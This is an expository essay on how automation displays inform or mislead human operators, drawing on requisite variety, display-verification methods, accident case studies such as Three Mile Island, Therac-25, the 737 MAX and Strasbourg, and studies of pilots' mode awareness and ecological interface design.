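Ashby presents it as a game. A disturbance happens, a regulator picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. The regulator wants to keep the number of different outcomes small, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room at 20 degrees in any weather. In one of his tables there are nine possible disturbances and three possible responses, and a given response never leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances. Each outcome can then come up at most three times, once for each response, so nine disturbances produce at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes, however cleverly the regulator plays. With variety measured in logarithms, this becomes

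V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

For example, with eight disturbances (3 bits) and two responses (1 bit), the regulator can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than four (2 bits). Only more variety in the responses can lower this number.

An operator can't respond differently to two situations that look the same to her. Principia Cybernetica Web's entry *Law of Requisite Variety* includes a version of the law in which the available information limits how much appropriate selection a regulator can do. If an operator has nine buttons and only a three-symbol display to go on, she can in effect make only three different responses. If nine faults each need their own button, three symbols are too few, however well they are drawn.

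The law is based on the number of disturbances, so the display doesn't have to match the machine's complexity. The law holds only if a fixed response never gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Another of Ashby's tables, with five disturbances and four responses, doesn't meet this condition. One response gives outcome *a* for four of the disturbances, and another gives *a* for the fifth. An operator who wants *a* needs only those two responses, and the display only has to show whether the fifth disturbance has happened. Ashby excludes such tables from the basic law and covers them in an extension, where each repetition of an outcome lowers the limit.

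A display can also have enough symbols but not the right ones. The designer of the HOLD autopilot could add fifty symbols for cabin temperature and fuel flow, and the operator still wouldn't know what the button does. Ashby said the law is about how outcomes can be arranged in a table and "owes nothing to experiment". So it can show that a display has too few symbols, but not that a display is good or that anyone will notice the symbols in time.

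*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presents a related theorem that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. This match allows several states of the system to correspond to one state of the regulator, so the theorem does not require an operator to have a complete mental model of the machine. For example, a driver who thinks of the transmission as having five conditions, when it has eight, can still have a good enough model in this sense.

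### Where the machine model comes from

Heymann and Degani treat the description of the machine and the statement of the task as given and "beyond dispute". The method's answer is trustworthy only if both are correct. If the engineer's description of the transmission had left out the jump from L3 to HIGH, the three-symbol display would have passed every check, and the mistake would have gone unnoticed until a driver pushed the lever in L3.

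They also assume that the same event in the same state always has the same result, and that the machine moves in distinct steps. They left machines whose behavior depends on timing, or on quantities that vary continuously, for future research. An aircraft's behavior depends on both, since its altitude changes smoothly and some of its modes change after a delay. An engineer can divide altitude into bands, but then has to show that the bands don't hide a difference that matters.

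Size is another obstacle. Eight states make 28 pairs, but a machine with twenty independent yes-or-no conditions has about a million states and roughly 550 billion pairs. Better algorithms help up to a point by not going through the pairs one by one. The description may also have to cover more than the machine. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, explains that failures in complex systems are hard to anticipate because they can come from unexpected interactions between the parts, including the people. *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model* (Bolton and Bass, 2010) addresses this larger problem for one programmable device and is largely about the limitations and tradeoffs involved.

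A sufficient display can still fail in use. Studies of airline cockpits have found pilots losing track of modes that were shown on the display in front of them. The method can only rule out confusion caused by missing information.

Learned models are AI systems whose internal representations come from training. In one sense the engineer has a perfect description of such a model, because the program computes each step exactly and she can save every number in it. But she has no way to sort those numbers into states that are alike for the task. For the transmission, a designer had decided in advance which states counted as LOW. Nobody did that for the internal states of a language model, and the events include any text that a user might type. The task is often vague as well. "Which speed will it enter next?" has three possible answers, but it is hard even to list the possible answers to "Will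 its advice be sound?" A small grouping also may not exist, in which case the smallest display that met the condition might be nearly as large as the model itself.

Engineers can still use the method on the ordinary software around a learned model. An AI agent that does office tasks might be running, paused or waiting for approval, and its designers wrote the rules for switching between these states. Engineers can check whether the display lets an operator predict what the pause button will do, for instance whether it stops an email that is already in the queue. The check wouldn't cover what the agent will write in the email.

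## What happens when the display and the machine disagree?

In their method, Heymann and Degani assume that the display depends on the machine's state. In a real machine, sensors, wires and software have to make that true, and sometimes they don't. The accidents involving Three Mile Island, the Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX are among the best-known cases, and the display failed the operators differently in each.

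### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to lower it. After the pressure dropped, the control system sent the valve a signal to close, and the valve's indicator light in the control room changed accordingly.

The valve had stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators relied on the light and believed the valve was shut. They also watched the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that the valve sits on, because they had learned never to let the system fill completely. The level was high, so when the emergency pumps came on automatically, the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The loss of water exposed much of the reactor core, and the heat severely damaged it.

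The level gauge correctly showed the water level in the pressurizer. But if the valve on top is open and water elsewhere in the system starts to boil, the steam can push water up into the pressurizer, raising the level there while the reactor runs out of water. Operators who thought the valve was shut took a high level to mean that there was plenty of water, though an operator who knew it was open might have worked out what was happening.

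The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators reasonably took the light to mean that the valve had closed, but it was still open. The Commission noted that the plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

The commission also found that more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged alarms ran more than an hour and a half behind. A relief valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps, but nobody told operators at other plants what to do if it happened to them. Other investigators attributed the accident to operator error. The commission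 agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but thought that this didn't explain the fundamental causes.

A Swiss incident suggests what a better light might have done. After the accident, Ross (1979) sent US plants an account of the incident on behalf of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences*. In 1974 a relief valve at the Beznau plant broke and stayed open. A switch on the valve's stem controlled its light, and gauges showed pressure and temperature rising in the tank that catches the discharge. The operator closed a second valve on the same pipe two or three minutes after the reactor shut down, and the core was unharmed. This is only one case, and the reactor was of a different make. The emergency pumps at Beznau also hadn't started yet, so the operator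 could not have made the mistake of turning them down.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment required a much stronger electron beam, which the machine converted to X-rays before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government files.

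"An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents" describes two overdoses at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, in the most detail. In the first, on March 21, 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key until the cursor reached the bottom of the screen. The screen showed her corrected settings, the word "verified" and the message "beam ready". She turned the beam on, and the machine stopped almost at once. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", which indicated a low-priority problem, and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested.

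Two parts of the program had used different versions of the operator's settings. One part had read the mode while it was still "x" and was preparing an X-ray beam. Setting the magnets for the beam took about 8 seconds, and the program could miss a correction made during that time. Another part read the corrected mode and moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The patient therefore got a beam of X-ray strength, concentrated on about a centimeter of his back. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, compared with the 180 his doctor had prescribed. The chambers that measured the dose could not accurately measure so much radiation and gave a low reading.

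The operator concluded that the machine had paused again and that the patient had received too small a dose. She was used to such pauses. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, mentions a clinic that averaged 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. A sheet on the machine explained malfunction 54 only as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later said meant a dose that was either too high or too low. So she pressed "P" to proceed, and the beam came on again. The patient, who died five months later, was in pain, but the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she didn't know until he pounded on the door.

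Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no government body officially investigated the accidents. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, tracked down the fault after a second patient at Tyler received a fatal overdose three weeks after the first. He and the operator retraced what she had typed and eventually got the same message. It appeared only if they made the correction quickly, which took Hager some practice, so an experienced operator was more likely to trigger the fault than a beginner. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce it until Hager told them about the speed. The company had itself made data entry faster by letting operators copy existing values with the return key, after early operators complained that entering a treatment took too long.

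The word "verified" appeared when the values that the operator had set by hand in the treatment room matched those she had typed at the console. Leveson and Turner found no sign that the software checked whether the beam and the turntable matched. The message could therefore correctly report that the two sets of values agreed and still give an operator false confidence about everything else.

This explanation covers only the two Tyler accidents. According to *Therac-25*, a teaching case study, a different software fault caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, and nobody can determine which faults caused the other three accidents.

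### Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing. This made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too far and risk a stall. To make the new aircraft handle like the old ones, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

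The cockpit had no light or message to show that MCAS was active. The pilots of Lion Air flight 610, which took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, had plenty of other signals. A stall warning shook the captain's control column, and his instruments showed a different speed and altitude from the first officer's. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, plots this difference from the flight recorder. None of the signals was about MCAS, and some were false because they came from the same faulty sensor.

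A repair shop had miscalibrated that sensor, so its readings were too high and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots pulled it up. It is hard to know exactly what the pilots concluded, but they can't have blamed MCAS, because neither the manual nor their training had mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, and ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* reports 189 deaths. Another 157 people died on March 10, 2019, when false sensor readings set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight.

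KNKT's list of contributing factors, which World of Aviation reprinted, includes Boeing's decision to let MCAS rely on a single sensor, its mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction, and the lack of guidance in manuals and training. The aircraft's alert for disagreement between its two angle sensors also never came on, because Boeing had not enabled it correctly.

Skraaning and colleagues call this seeing-through transparency by design, and their evidence comes from Boeing's own documents. Boeing had considered a light to indicate an MCAS failure, but later merged it with the failure light for an older trim system. In emails to the regulator, the developers asked to remove MCAS from the crew manual and the training material. However, it would be too generous to Boeing to attribute all of this to a theory about pilots' attention.

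The minutes of one Boeing meeting include a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification and training. That was a reason to keep both regulators and pilots from noticing it. Skraaning and colleagues think Boeing's designers may also have worried about showing pilots too much, but found little documentation of this.

The failure light might not have helped much. In both crashes MCAS responded to a false reading as its designers intended, so the software would have detected no failure unless it had compared the two sensors. Skraaning and colleagues also overstate slightly when they write that pilots had no way to infer what MCAS was doing. A wheel beside each pilot's knee turns whenever the stabilizer moves. But it also turns in ordinary flight, when other automatic functions adjust the stabilizer, so pilots could see from the wheel that the stabilizer was moving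 but not why.

Skraaning and colleagues still accept silent automation where it is safe, such as electronic stability control in cars, which corrects skids without the driver noticing and saves thousands of lives a year. They speculate that a silent MCAS might also have been safe if it had used several sensors.

### Three different faults

At Three Mile Island, the indicator on the control panel showed whether a signal had been sent to close the valve, when the operators needed to know whether the valve was closed. An engineer could have found this fault in an afternoon by sending the signal while holding the valve open.

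The Therac-25 would nearly always have passed the same kind of check. The screen and the machine disagreed only when the operator corrected a mistyped letter within a few seconds, so a tester had to vary the timing as well as the settings to find the fault. AECL's quality assurance manager cited 2,700 hours of testing but later clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

The cockpit display had no symbol for MCAS, so there was nothing to compare with the system's behavior. The display was insufficient by the standards set out earlier, because the same indications could appear whether the stabilizer would stay where it was or was about to move again. Heymann and Degani's method could also miss this problem, because engineers who think of a function as part of the background are likely to leave it out of their description of the machine.

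### How often did the same displays work?

Accident reports can show how a display misled someone, but they are a poor guide to how often displays mislead people. The Tyler center had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 before the first overdose there, but nobody counted how many times its operators had corrected a setting without harm. Successes also leave fewer records. The NRC learned the details of the Beznau incident almost five years after it happened, when it was looking for stuck valves following Three Mile Island.

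The 737 MAX allows an unusually close comparison because the same aircraft had flown to Jakarta the night before with the same faulty sensor. KNKT found that the crew on that flight had similar problems, but they landed safely after using the standard checklist for a stabilizer that moves by itself, which works whatever the cause. So a crew could survive without a display for MCAS or any knowledge of it. But that crew did not record the checklist or the continuous stall warning in the aircraft's log, and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives quotes KNKT's finding that this made things harder for the mechanics and the next crew. The missing sensor alert probably mattered most here, because an alert would have given the mechanics a reason to check the sensor.

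Hindsight also shapes these accounts. The President's Commission wrote that the operators at Three Mile Island did not heed other indications of the open valve. That is true, but the commission knew which of the 100 alarms mattered and had data from a special recorder that the reactor's manufacturer had happened to leave in place after start-up. Leveson and Turner warn in their own account that their documents may contain errors, that they had little information about how AECL developed its software, and that it is hard not to filter a story unintentionally.

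### What changed afterwards

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants to show the position of relief valves in the control room. On June 9, 1985, the Davis-Besse plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, and a relief valve failed to close promptly. According to the NRC, the plant now had an acoustic monitor on the pipe below the valve, but the monitor's light was on a wall several feet from the control panel, and the operator didn't look at it. A new screen meant to summarize the plant's safety was out of order. The operator saw a steady pressure reading and wrongly assumed that the valve had closed. He shut the backup valve anyway, because training since Three Mile Island had made him wary of the relief valve.

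The new display was accurate and sufficient on this point, but the operator didn't notice it. The training worked better. The summary screens were unreliable elsewhere too. In a 1985 survey of six plants, two had no working screen and three had trouble keeping theirs available. The acoustic monitors have helped at other times. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Safety Relief Valves Fail to Provide Safety or Relief* describes how operators at the Pilgrim plant in 2013 tried three times to open a relief valve, saw from the acoustic monitor that it hadn't responded, and used two others.

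AECL's remedies for the Therac-25 relied less on the operator. They included a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too strong, and a separate sensor for the turntable's position. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had insisted on hardware protection, partly because it kept learning of new software problems. In one, if an operator entered a very low dose, the machine could substitute a value from another table without showing it. Leveson and Turner report that an FDA official said in 1987 he could not be certain all such faults were gone, but was confident the new safety features would prevent further catastrophes.

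The best evidence for this approach comes from an older machine, the Therac-20, which had the same software fault but kept its independent protective circuits. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students started using the machine, sometimes three times a week. He traced this to the unusual ways beginners edited their settings. The same fault had killed two patients in Tyler, but on the Therac-20 the circuits kept the beam from turning on, whether or not the operator read the display correctly.

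Boeing and the US aviation regulator first responded to the Lion Air crash with written instructions to pilots. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came four months later, so the instructions were evidently not enough. Boeing then changed MCAS. It now turns on only if both angle sensors agree, it activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Boeing also added MCAS to the manuals and the training. Airlines began flying the 737 MAX again in late 2020, but because Boeing changed the software and the training together, the aircraft's record since then can't show how much knowing about MCAS helps pilots.

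## Why do operators lose track of automation that displays its mode?

The operator at Davis-Besse had an accurate light for the relief valve but didn't look at it. Airline pilots also lose track of their autopilot's settings, even though the cockpit displays them to two trained people for the whole flight.

Most of the trouble comes from modes, which are settings that change what the same command or reading means, as caps lock does on a keyboard. People make a mode error when they do the right thing for one mode while the machine is in another. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied these errors in cockpits. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), they point out that most earlier research was about simple devices such as word processors, which did nothing until the user acted. A typist who has left caps lock on also sees the mistake almost at once.

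An autopilot can change mode by itself. On the Boeing 737-300, a pilot could select a fixed rate of climb or descent. If holding that rate took the airspeed too far from its target, the autopilot switched to a mode that protected the speed instead of the rate. This was a sensible safety feature, but it meant the aircraft could suddenly climb or descend much faster or slower without any pilot input.

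A mode can also change as a side effect of another command. Sarter and Woods describe a mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines idle and the autopilot ignores altitude limits that the pilots entered earlier. Pilots could select it directly, but it also came on if they dialed in a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Sarter and Woods think this contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, which was too late to recover with the engines at idle.

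### The crash near Strasbourg

On January 20, 1992, an Air Inter A320 from Lyon was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. It began its final descent in the right place, but at about 3,300 feet per minute instead of the intended 800 or so. It hit a mountain about a minute later, and 87 of the 96 people on board died.

The pilots could set the autopilot's descent by angle or by vertical speed. Both modes used the same knob and the same small window. The window showed "-3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees and "-33" for 3,300 feet per minute, leaving off the last two zeros. The captain had mentioned an angle of 3.3 degrees when he briefed the approach. To set it, he had to press a mode button in the middle of the panel and then turn the knob, which was farther to the right. Next to the knob was a button that looked identical to the mode button but changed the altitude units. If he forgot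 the mode button or pressed the wrong one, and then dialed in the figures he had in mind, he would have commanded a dive at 3,300 feet per minute.

This explanation is unconfirmed. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) leaves three hypotheses open. The captain may have believed he had changed the mode when he hadn't. He may have meant to use vertical speed but set 33 without thinking, because he had just calculated that number. Or he may have done everything correctly, and the panel passed the wrong instruction to the autopilot.

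The Commission could not establish the cause with certainty. Its chapter of conclusions, *Direct Causes of the Accident*, calls a mistake by the crew "quite probable" and a fault in the panel "very improbable". *Airbus A320-111*, a summary of the report by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses a slightly stronger phrase for the crew's mistake, "highly probable". A panel fault was at least possible, because investigators confirmed that a faulty memory chip in another aircraft's panel had corrupted the value that the pilot selected.

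If the panel was at fault, the display showed one thing while the autopilot did another, as at Three Mile Island. If the captain made a mistake, the display was accurate and showed enough to tell the two modes apart, so it would probably have passed Heymann and Degani's test on this point. The window had the decimal point and small letters naming the mode. Each pilot's main flight display also named the mode and drew a white box around the label for ten seconds after a change.

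The Commission of Investigation explains how pilots could miss these mode indications. The letters in the window were about a third the size of the digits, and a pilot could read them only from directly in front. He might notice the white box on the main display out of the corner of his eye, but he had to look almost straight at the label to read it. Pilots learned to check every setting on the main display, which showed the target heading, altitude and airspeed but not the target angle or vertical speed. If the captain pressed the wrong button, he needed to notice that the label had not changed.

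The crew then missed stronger signals. The vertical speed reading turned amber about 40 seconds before the crash. Twelve seconds later the captain noticed that the aircraft was going too fast and extended the airbrakes, but he doesn't seem to have asked why it was speeding up. Both pilots were busy lining the aircraft up with the runway after a late change of plan. They communicated little, skipped height checks, and had only 162 and 61 hours on the A320. The airline had not fitted the aircraft with a ground proximity warning.

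The crash had so many other causes that it is weak evidence of how much the display mattered. The Commission says it could not show a direct causal link between the layout and the accident. But it found that pilots often made this type of error while training on the A320, and that some had made it in airline service with dangerous results. These errors suggest that the problem was not confined to one tired or badly matched crew.

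### How well do pilots follow the modes?

Sarter and Woods studied this question in three ways, all on the Boeing 737-300. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and got 135 replies. The ratings were much like those in Earl Wiener's earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots, where about 55 percent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods also asked for specific incidents and received 28 reports about mode changes that the pilots hadn't commanded and 38 about how the system calculated a descent. Another 54 reports were about the system rejecting entries because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software.

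Pilots who have had a bad surprise may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire, so these numbers can't show how common the problems were. Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft and saw the same kinds of difficulty. The crews learned the basic operations quickly. In later sessions they could follow set procedures for standard tasks but had trouble saying what the system would do in an unusual situation.

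In the third study, twenty pilots each flew an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for an airline, and six were finishing their training. During the flight, the experimenters gave them tasks and asked what the automation would do.

| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Routine work, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern | fewer than 6 had any difficulty |
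| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 said at once that they would disconnect the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main mode labels during takeoff | 5 named both |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |
| Get out of the automatic approach mode late in the approach | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

The aborted takeoff is probably the most worrying result. The autothrottle sets engine power automatically, and below 64 knots it will push the throttles forward again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. When the pilots described, before takeoff, how they would abort, 16 of the 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle. One of the four who included it did so only because he thought it was standard procedure. Some pilots might have done better with their hands on the throttles.

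In a different test, the experimenters cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, which made two indications disappear from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the instrument. "Several minutes" is an observer's estimate, because Sarter and Woods didn't measure the times precisely. The delay still fits the Strasbourg case, where the clue may also have been something missing.

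The pilots with airline experience did clearly better on only three of the tasks. Sarter and Woods think ordinary flights teach pilots little about the unusual cases, because pilots can get by with a few modes they know well. Some pilots were also unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. If this is common, surveys will underestimate the problem, because pilots can't report gaps they haven't discovered.

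Nobody in these studies recorded where pilots looked. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens later tracked the eyes of 20 experienced airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, in an experiment published in 2007. The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude much more than at the mode labels. They often didn't check that the mode they had selected was the one they got, and they often missed automatic mode changes. At other times they looked at the label but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft.

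Operators can lose track of a displayed mode in at least two ways, by not looking at it or by looking without taking it in. A bigger or brighter label would mostly help with the first. Eye tracking can't fully separate the two. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* warns that a pilot may look at an indication without becoming aware of it, and may also know what it shows without having looked. For example, a pilot who has just pressed the altitude-hold button and felt the aircraft level off may not need to read the label.

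### Lack of practice or lack of feedback?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had predicted much of this from studying industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argues that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skills and knowledge of how the process behaves, but both get worse without practice. Operators also need an up-to-date sense of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this up, whereas someone who takes over from a failed computer has to act without it.

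She thought watching was a bad job for people anyway. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display. And if the computer makes decisions faster and from more information than a person could, the operator can't check them as they happen.

Donald Norman, who helped develop the theory of the two gulfs, blames poor feedback rather than automation itself in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989). In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated, without alerting the crew, until it could no longer keep the aircraft stable. The aircraft then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

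Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead. To the captain, this would also be a kind of automation, since someone else would be flying. But the first officer would probably have said that he was having to correct more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the reason.

Norman also describes a case without automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer didn't realize, partly because this captain hardly ever answered him. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman takes this as evidence that silence is the problem, whoever or whatever is flying. It is good evidence that people can lose track without automation. However,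 the first officers were watching someone else fly, which is close to the job Bainbridge thinks people do badly, so her explanation would also predict these results.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Two years before the China Airlines dive, Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the trend is out of control. She wanted the automatic system to watch for such trends itself. The papers disagree about how much a better display can do. Bainbridge thought operators would stop watching any screen, however good, if the computer hardly ever failed. She suggested that they control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or at least practice on a simulator.

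The Strasbourg crash mostly supports Norman's view that the problem is poor feedback. The captain had about 8,800 flying hours, most of them on older aircraft, so years of watching an A320 fly itself had not eroded his skills. He was flying a new aircraft with two modes that looked nearly the same. The missing radio signal in Sarter and Woods's simulator also points to poor feedback, because the pilots were looking in the right place but the display gave them too little to notice. In the Naval Research Laboratory's experiment, how quickly people took over also depended on the interface, although the computer had done the same work for all of them.

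The best evidence for Bainbridge's side comes from Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris's *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They gave people navigation decisions to make with varying amounts of help from a computer program, and then the program failed. Those who had relied on full automation were slower to decide afterwards and had worse situation awareness. They had mostly perceived the facts but understood less of what the facts meant. People who had kept some control over the decisions were less affected. Endsley and Kiris considered poor vigilance and changes in feedback, but concluded that the most likely explanation was that people had gone from working out the problem themselves to monitoring the program's answers.

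This supports Bainbridge's point about involvement more than her point about lost skill, because skills have little time to decay in a short experiment. The experiment by Kessel and Wickens described earlier, where people who had trained by hand became better monitors, also supports the point about involvement. The aborted takeoff does too, because a pilot who has to stop at 40 knots has no time to read a mode label and reason about it, so he has to know already what the autothrottle will do.

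Poor feedback and poor knowledge also make each other worse. Sarter and Woods argue that pilots can't learn from flying with automation if they can't see what it is doing, and that they can't interpret the labels they do see if their mental model is faulty. Norman later described his article as an argument that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it become complacent. Bainbridge made a similar argument in 1983.

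On this evidence, better feedback should help operators notice that something has changed. It probably helps less when operators notice the change but don't know what it means. Those operators need practice or a simpler machine.

### After Strasbourg

The A320's designers could fix the confusion between 3.3 and 33 fairly easily. According to the FAA, the window now shows all four digits, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appears as "-3300". The main display also shows the target angle or vertical speed, as the Commission had asked.

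In *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the Commission criticized all new-generation aircraft for naming modes in small letters and numbers that pilots must look at directly and decode. It also noted that the navigation screen showed the aircraft's position over the ground on a detailed map but had no matching picture of its height above the terrain, which may be one reason the Strasbourg crew concentrated on the map. Sarter and Woods suggest reducing the number of modes, but they expect resistance because airlines want different features and each mode is usually the most efficient one for some situation.

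Pilots still sometimes miss what the automation has done. In March 2024, the autothrottle of a TUI Boeing 737-800 disengaged as the crew began a takeoff from Bristol. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the engines produced much less thrust than the crew had planned, and that neither pilot noticed during the takeoff run, although the gauges showed it. The aircraft left the ground close to the end of the runway. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it involved the same kind of system that 16 of the 20 pilots in Sarter and Woods's study had misjudged three decades earlier.

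## Can a display show why a physical system behaves as it does?

A pilot who notices a new mode label still has to work out what it means for the aircraft. In the late 1980s, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen began designing displays for industrial plants that would show operators more of what a change means for the system. Their method, ecological interface design, is probably the most serious attempt to show the workings of a complex plant in symbols.

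Rasmussen worked at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, which had studied the safety of nuclear plants since the 1960s. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) reports that researchers there reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, and found that the errors behind them arose when people faced unfamiliar situations that the designers had not anticipated. Designers usually chose what to display by listing possible events and working out what an operator would need to diagnose each one, but this method can't cover events that nobody has thought of.

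Vicente and Rasmussen started instead from how the plant behaves when it works properly. Because of the plant's design and purpose, its measurements must be related in certain ways. They call these relationships constraints, and a fault breaks at least one of them. If the display shows every constraint that matters to the plant's goals, an operator has a chance of noticing a fault that nobody anticipated.

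### From purposes to pumps

Traditional control rooms gave each sensor its own indicator. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, ask the reader to imagine tying shoes this way. You type commands to a pair of robot arms and can't see the laces, only 15 gauges that show the coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. Even if every reading were accurate, you would have trouble telling that a lace had snapped.

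One way to decide what a display should show is to use Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same plant at several levels, usually five for an industrial process. For anything at one level, the level above explains why it is there and the level below explains how the plant achieves it. A heater, for example, is there to supply heat, which maintains the energy stored in a tank and so keeps the water at the right temperature.

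Their example is DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a simulated plant in which two streams of water feed two tanks. The operator controls six valves, two pumps and two heaters, and has to keep one tank at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while meeting the demand for water from each. The plant responds slowly, and because either stream can feed either tank, a change meant for one tank can disturb the other.

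| Level | What it describes in DURESS | On an ordinary plant diagram? | On the ecological display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | the target temperatures and the demand for water | yes | marks on the scales |
| Abstract function | conservation of mass and energy | no | balance figures for each tank |
| Generalized function | supplying, storing, heating and removing water | no | bars for flow and heating rates |
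| Physical function | valves, pumps and heaters, and their settings | yes | pointers and on/off labels |
| Physical form | where the parts are | yes | the layout of the screen |

An ordinary diagram of pumps and valves shows the operator what she is trying to achieve and what she can adjust, but she has to rely on her own knowledge of the physics that connects the two.

### Finding two missing units of water

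Suppose water flows into a tank at 8 units per second and out at 5. Water doesn't appear or vanish, so the volume should rise by 3 units per second:

rate of change of volume = inflow − outflow = 8 − 5 = 3

If the volume rises by only 1 unit per second, 2 units are unaccounted for. The tank may be leaking, or a sensor may be wrong.

The ordinary diagram shows the operator open valves and a slowly rising level, both of which look normal. To discover that water is missing, she has to estimate the inflow from the valve settings, subtract the outflow, time the rise in the level and compare the two rates. She would probably do this only if she already suspected a leak.

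The ecological display draws the equation as two bars, with inflow at the top and outflow at the bottom, and a line joining their ends. If the inflow is 8 units and the outflow is 5, the line leans by 3 units, which represents how fast the volume should rise. If the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the volume should stay constant. Vicente and Rasmussen compare the figure to a funnel, which empties when the bottom is wider than the top.

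When the tank leaks, the line's slope still matches a rise of 3, but the level beside it rises at only a third of that rate. The figure doesn't print "2 units missing", so the operator has to notice the mismatch herself. But she can see the expected and actual rates together, without having to remember the equation.

A second figure does the same for temperature, which depends on how much energy and how much water the tank holds. It has a diagonal line whose slope changes with the volume. Another line runs across from the energy level, meets the diagonal and drops to the temperature scale. If the temperature starts to drift, the operator can check the diagonal. If it has moved, the volume has changed, and she should look at the mass balance. If it hasn't, the cause is in the energy balance, where she can check whether the heater, the incoming water or the outflow has changed. For a tank of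 water, then, the display comes close to answering the pilots' question "why is it doing that?"

The figure also shows why the order of actions matters. If she sets the temperature first and then changes the volume, the diagonal tilts and the temperature goes wrong again. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by Moray, Lootsteen and Pajak (1986) on a similar system, where most people took about 12 attempts to learn to settle the volume first. Vicente and Rasmussen expected people to learn this faster from the figure.

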